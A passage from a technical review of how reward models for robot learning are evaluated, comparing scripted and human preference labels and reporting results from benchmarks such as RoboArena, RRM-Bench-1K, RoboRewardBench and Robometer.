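Researchers often use scripted teachers to compare learning methods. For that purpose, scores can differ between human and scripted labels as long as the methods rank the same under both. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels are suitable for developing methods, but they tested only one method, so it isn't possible to tell from their data whether rankings would stay the same.

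Kim and colleagues provide better evidence because they trained three kinds of reward model on both human and scripted labels. One scores each step separately, like the models in B-Pref. Another uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps. Their own model, Preference Transformer, scores each step in the light of what came before and also learns how much weight the step should have, so the total for a segment is

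$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

A single striking moment, such as a fall, can then decide a comparison. In one example, the weights rose sharply when Ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

They used each reward model to train policies on fixed datasets, with eight runs per dataset. Manipulation scores are success rates, and the others are scaled so that random movement scores 0 and an expert 100. Each figure is an average over four datasets:

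| Tasks | Labels | Single-step model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Ant in a maze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Manipulation | Script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Manipulation | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The three models rank in the same order with scripted and human labels on the maze and manipulation tasks. On the hopping and walking tasks, the LSTM leads with scripted labels, but Preference Transformer leads with human ones. One Hopper dataset causes this difference, and its results varied greatly between runs. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer leads with both kinds of label.

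The size of the lead varies more than the order of the models. On hopping and walking, Preference Transformer beats the single-step model by half a point with scripted labels and by 21 points with human labels. A researcher who had tested only with scripted labels might have concluded that the more complex model wasn't worth using. Both simpler models scored lower on average with human labels than with scripted ones in every group of tasks, even the fairly easy hopping and walking tasks. Kim and colleagues warn that scripted tests can mislead for this reason.

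Some datasets can't show whether one model or type of label is better than another. On one walking dataset that includes expert behaviour, all six combinations of model and label scored between 108 and 111. Li and colleagues found that such data can produce a good policy even when the reward is wrong.

Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used people outside the research team to check one comparison. Their method, SDP, trains the reward model before any preferences arrive to give the lowest possible reward to movements from a random policy. With a scripted teacher, adding SDP to four existing methods on nine tasks significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of 36 cases and never significantly harmed either.

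Sixteen people then trained policies with PEBBLE, with and without SDP. Seven worked on swinging up a pendulum and twelve on swinging up a pole attached to a cart; three did both. Each run used only 40 or 48 preferences. SDP still had a significant advantage on each task in learning speed, final performance or both, and on the cart task it did about as well with people as with the scripted teacher.

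This is good evidence that SDP's advantage doesn't depend on scripted labels, but the tasks made it easy for people to agree with a script. A viewer can see how high a pole has swung, and the instructions were to prefer the clip in which it swung higher. People would have much more room to disagree with a script on a task such as clearing a table.

### Whether better noise models would help

A scripted teacher can imitate several of the human habits described above. B-Pref's teachers can skip pairs and declare ties, and the teacher that Wu and colleagues fitted to a vision-language model makes most of its mistakes on close pairs. Imitating these habits is worthwhile because ties alone may explain much of the human advantage in the first round of the walker study.

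However, noise can't reproduce a person's disagreement with the scripted reward about which segment is better. Suppose the flipped Ant earns 3 points more than the upright one because it is closer to the goal. B-Pref's random teacher prefers the flipped robot 95% of the time with a rationality constant of 1, and 57% of the time with a constant of 0.1. No positive constant brings this rate below 50%, whereas a person would choose the upright robot almost every time. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors, but here it only makes a reward model more likely to score the flipped robot higher.

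The delivery study by Knox and colleagues tested this point. Before comparing partial return with regret, they fitted a scaling factor for each, which has the same effect as choosing the best noise level. Partial return still predicted people's choices less well, so a poorly chosen noise level can't explain its higher loss.

Changing what the teacher measures is more promising. In simulation, a researcher can train a strong policy on the scripted reward, estimate its values and label segments by regret, much as the oracle in *PAWS* can use a Q-function. Such a teacher might well reject the flipped Ant even though the script has no term for flipping, because a robot stuck on its back can't reach the goal, so its state has a low value. It still wouldn't penalize an arm that slams into a button, because the impact doesn't reduce later reward in the simulation. Someone would have to notice that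 people mind the impact and add a term for it to the script.

Less noise isn't always better. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The risky action is better only if the prize is more than 10. A perfect teacher that compares outcomes always ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, so it gives the same labels whether the prize is 9 or 11. A teacher whose errors depend on the size of the difference provides more information, because the frequency of its mistakes indicates how far apart the rewards are.

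### The case for scripted teachers

The strongest argument for scripts is that they let researchers diagnose failures. When Tien and colleagues used a perfect scripted teacher, they could rule out bad labels as the cause of their failed policies. With human labels, the same failures might have come from careless judges, an ambiguous instruction or a preference that the model couldn't represent. Researchers can also control a script's flaws, as in B-Pref.

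Experiments are also much easier to repeat with a scripted teacher. After the first round in the walker study, the policies trained on human labels and those trained on scripted labels behaved differently, so each needed labels for its own clips. A researcher who compares five methods over ten runs needs 50 sets of labels, which a program can supply at almost no cost. Human labelling can also introduce accidental variation. Christiano and colleagues attribute the irregular progress of one Hopper run to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

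Human labels take more labour when they need to be more reliable. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated the labour for 5,000 labels at about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for the same run. The walker study used the majority of 50 answers for each pair, which required about 280,000 judgements for up to 6,000 pairs. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, those judgements would take 230 to 390 hours.

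Offline experiments avoid most of this labelling work because the recorded behaviour doesn't change, so researchers can reuse one set of human labels for every method and run. Kim and colleagues needed no more than 10 minutes of labelling for most of their datasets and one or two hours for the rest, and they used the same labels for all three reward models. For tests of this kind, the work of collecting human labels is a weak reason to rely on a script alone.

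Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning published between 2012 and 2024, excluding work on language models. They found that fewer than half included tests with people other than the authors. Of the studies that did, only 41% included non-experts.

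## Tests on recorded robot executions

The people in those studies judged simulated robots, which can fail only in ways that the simulator represents. Recordings of physical robots also show spilled food, collisions and torn napkins, so they can reveal failures that simulated tests miss. But the recordings have no scripted reward, so people have to supply the ground truth.

### Human rankings of RoboArena executions

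*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions who test general-purpose policies on one standard type of robot. They completed more than 600 pairwise evaluations of seven policies. An evaluator writes an instruction, and several policies attempt it from similar starting positions. The evaluator, who doesn't know which policy is which, scores each attempt from 0 to 100, then picks the better of two attempts and explains the choice.

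*Position* used these scores to test three reward models that work from video. ReWind learns from successful demonstrations and from altered copies of them that stand in for failures. GVL prompts a VLM, here GPT-5, to score progress frame by frame. Dopamine is a VLM further trained on progress labels. The paper added up each model's scores over the course of each execution, then calculated label accuracy against the evaluator's scores for attempts at the same task, leaving out ties.

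Accuracy was 72% to 77% for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would score 50%. Inconsistency among the evaluators may explain some of the disagreement, since people in the walker study often disagreed with one another about the same clips.

In the recordings, the models also make mistakes that a person would notice at once. In one recording, which comes from the paper's own laboratory rather than RoboArena, a two-armed robot has to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but the scores from all three models keep rising. In another, the scores from GVL and ReWind keep rising while a robot spills nuts outside the plate.

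Adding up the scores may make the models look worse than they are. Suppose a model estimates progress at five moments in two attempts:

| Attempt | Estimated progress | Total | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the object at the end | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Succeeds slowly | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 | 2.0 | 1 |

The model detects the drop, but the failed attempt still has the higher total score. Comparing final scores would rank the attempts correctly. The use of total scores can't explain the results for the lid and the nuts, where the scores rose during the failure itself.

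*Position* attributes the errors to too few failures in the training data, and tests this by adding examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of a failure improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks, so a model might gain less on a new task.

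### Labels for lost progress

A single score for an attempt doesn't show when the attempt went wrong. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos in which learned policies attempt 52 tasks on five types of robot. They labelled the videos in three steps.

1. They listed the conditions that earn credit in each task and decided whether the credit lasts. A book has to stay on the shelf to count, whereas some required actions keep their credit after the robot moves on.
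2. Annotators went through each execution frame by frame and marked when the robot met a condition, failed an attempt or lost something it had achieved.
3. A program turned these marks into a score for the state of the task at each moment.

In one execution, a robot puts a book back and then knocks the shelf over, so the score drops to 0. A tally of completed actions would have ended at 0.25.

The benchmark has fewer separate executions than videos, because many videos show the same execution from another camera or with a narrower instruction. The task-state score and the tally of actions end differently in 73 executions, more than a third of the total, so there must be fewer than 220 executions.

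Four groups of videos, called *contrast suites*, test situations in which a misleading cue can earn credit:

- *Action–Effect*: the robot makes the right movement without the required effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- *Semantic/Ordered Constraint*: the robot handles the wrong object, puts an object in the wrong place or does things in the wrong order.
- *Persistence/Reversal*: the robot achieves something and then loses it.
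- *Visibility*: the camera doesn't fully show what the evaluator needs to see.

### What a clock can score

Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including 19 built for robots and seven general-purpose vision-language models. They also tested a control that ignores what the video shows and returns the fraction of its running time that has passed. Any test this control passes can therefore be passed without judging what the robot did.

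Three tests checked the evaluators' scores. The first, VOC, was the Pearson correlation between scores and elapsed time, calculated only on successful executions. The second, endpoint ranking, used Kendall's coefficient to compare final scores with how much of the task each attempt had completed. The third checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the task state over one-second steps in which the state rose or fell.

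For falls, *recall* is the share of real falls that the evaluator detects, and *precision* is the share of its predicted falls that are real. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

It is low if either is low. The table compares the clock with five of the evaluators:

| Evaluator | VOC | Endpoint ranking | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
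| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, scoring whole videos | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

The clock has a perfect VOC by construction, but it gives every execution the same final score, so it can't rank them. Its score also never falls during an execution.

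*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboReward-4B, a VLM trained to grade a finished attempt from 1 to 5. It detects only about 75 of the 1,702 falls (4.4% recall), and its precision is 20.9%. It misses most falls mainly because five grades are too coarse to register most changes, and its output stays the same in 73% of the steps. The benchmark also uses the model outside its original purpose, to grade attempts that are still in progress.

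Falls make up about a tenth of the steps, so a program that predicted a fall at every step would have an F1 of about 0.18. RoboReward-4B scores below this and Robometer only slightly above it. GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest F1 but misses about three quarters of the falls.

On executions where the task state fell at some point or ended incomplete, the outputs of 17 of the 27 evaluators usually followed elapsed time more closely than the task state.

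### Endpoint ranking and step-by-step credit

RoboReward-4B misses nearly every fall but is good at finding successful attempts. When Liang, Lin and colleagues kept the 10% of executions to which it gave the highest final scores, 93% were fully complete, compared with 47% of executions chosen at random. VLAC-Cut is better at detecting falls, with the highest falling F1 of the robot evaluators that use one camera, but worse at finding successful attempts. In the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites, it gave half of the failed executions a final score at least as high as the median for complete attempts at the same task.

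A model can have one of these abilities without the other because endpoint ranking uses only the last score. Suppose a robot shelves a book, knocks it off and shelves it again. A model whose score rises steadily from 0 to 1 fails to show the setback when the book falls, but its final score is correct.

Another model might detect every gain and loss but get their sizes wrong. Suppose it adds 0.3 when the book goes onto the shelf and subtracts 0.1 when it falls off. An attempt that shelves and loses the book three times ends at 0.6, while one that succeeds the first time ends at 0.3. The model therefore ranks the failure higher, and a policy rewarded for changes in this score would earn twice as much for the failure as for the success.

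A researcher can use a learned reward model to select good recordings for a policy to imitate, even if the model would be unsafe as a step-by-step reward.

### Wrong places and hidden outcomes

Evaluators detect some kinds of failure much better than others. General-purpose VLMs that scored whole videos detected 12% to 39% of the falls in task state after the robot dropped or failed to release an object, but at most 6% after it put an object in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like success to a viewer who hasn't checked the instruction. In one recording, a robot puts a product in the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full progress.

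Several robot evaluators responded to wrong placements more often, but none detected more than half of them. Only 54 of the falls came from wrong placements, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Evaluators can also misjudge an execution when the camera doesn't show the outcome. In one successful execution, the robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer and closes it. Claude Opus 5.5 gives a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which doesn't show the opener going in. Across the benchmark, 24 of 26 evaluators tracked changes less well from views with missing evidence.

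None of the evaluators had a "can't tell" option. On 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general-purpose VLMs predicted a rise in 55% to 99% of steps when they compared two frames at a time. The prompt allowed only a rise or a fall, so some of these answers were forced guesses. When the same VLMs scored the whole video, their scores stayed nearly constant.

### Whether higher benchmark scores lead to better policies

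Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also built RoboRewardBench, which has 2,831 recorded episodes from 14 types of robot. Models grade the final result of each episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and a model's error is its average distance from the correct grade. Their larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665. The highest was 1.607. If the correct grades were evenly spread, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

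People checked every test label, but many of the failures are artificial. About 1,000 episodes come from RoboArena and include natural failures. The rest started as successful demonstrations, which a program turned into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short.

Training on artificial failures of this kind reduced the smaller model's error from 1.450 to 0.845 on the whole benchmark, but barely changed it on the RoboArena episodes (0.797 without the artificial failures and 0.806 with them). Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that RoboArena covers too few situations to train a general model. The model may also have learned to recognise failures made in the same way as those in the test, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

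Grades are also less reliable labels than comparisons. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM to produce both for material based on RoboReward's videos. The grades contradicted the comparisons in about 20% of pairs, and the comparisons agreed better with human experts.

There is some evidence that lower grading error leads to better policies. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks, using reward models saved at different stages of training, and found a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy and policy performance. Because these models ranged from untrained to fully trained, the result is weaker evidence about small differences between good models.

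They then trained policies on a physical robot arm, with these success rates:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward 8B also has the lower error on the benchmark (0.665, against 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5), so the two models rank in the same order by benchmark error and by success rate. But this compares only two reward models on two tasks. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

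Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used a different evaluation set, with 976 executions from three institutions. They measured VOC on successful attempts, and used Kendall's coefficient to test whether final scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order. Comparing versions of their model shows how little VOC reveals about ranking:

| Training | VOC | Kendall |
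|---|---|---|
| Progress labels | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed executions added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

In a separate experiment on two simulated LIBERO tasks, policies learned fastest with the version trained on preferences and failures, which also ranked executions best. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. In these runs, the reward model was also used to detect success and end each attempt, so the gain didn't come only from better step-by-step scores.

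Good results on this evaluation set don't guarantee a better policy. In *Event2Reward*'s tests on LIBERO-Goal, Robometer appeared to make learning worse, even though its training data included LIBERO recordings.

### Limits of the recordings

RoboArena uses a single robot platform, so *Position*'s results may not apply to other robots. RRM-Bench-1K covers five types of robot, all of them arms. Its builders also selected executions with unusual failures. This makes the test harder, but error rates on it don't measure how often an evaluator would fail in ordinary use.

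In RRM-Bench-1K, the ground-truth score for partial completion depends on how people chose to assign credit in the task's rubric, as well as on what happened in the video. Two people could agree that a robot had shelved one of two books but disagree on whether that deserves half the credit.

Camera views limit the evidence further. About 36% of the benchmark's videos show only part of what is needed to judge the task, or not enough to judge it at all. Annotators could use the other cameras, so an evaluator given only one view may be marked wrong about something it could not see.

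### What simulation can copy

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can label lost progress without anyone watching a video. The program can record when a puck leaves the gripper or a drawer slides shut, then check whether the reward model's score falls at the same moment. This requires a success check that applies to each moment rather than to the whole episode.

Wrong destinations are just as easy to label. In one simulated task, *CriticHack* (2026) has a robot open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. An upper drawer is already partly open, and the program records a wrong-object failure if the robot opens it more than 20 mm further. In another task, the robot must stack a bright red cube but can pick up a decoy instead. The reward model receives only images, and the labels come from the simulator's exact state. As a control, the experiment also trains the same starting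 policy with the simulator's completion signal.

The other contrast suites would be easy to copy too. A program can check whether a switch moved after the robot pressed it, render the same execution from several cameras, and calculate how much of the relevant object each camera shows. The clock needs no labels, so any simulated study that reports VOC could include it.

People still have to decide what counts as bad behaviour, for example how hard a lid may hit a bowl. Recordings from physical robots can also show failures that a simulated test should include but that an engineer writing it from scratch may not think of.
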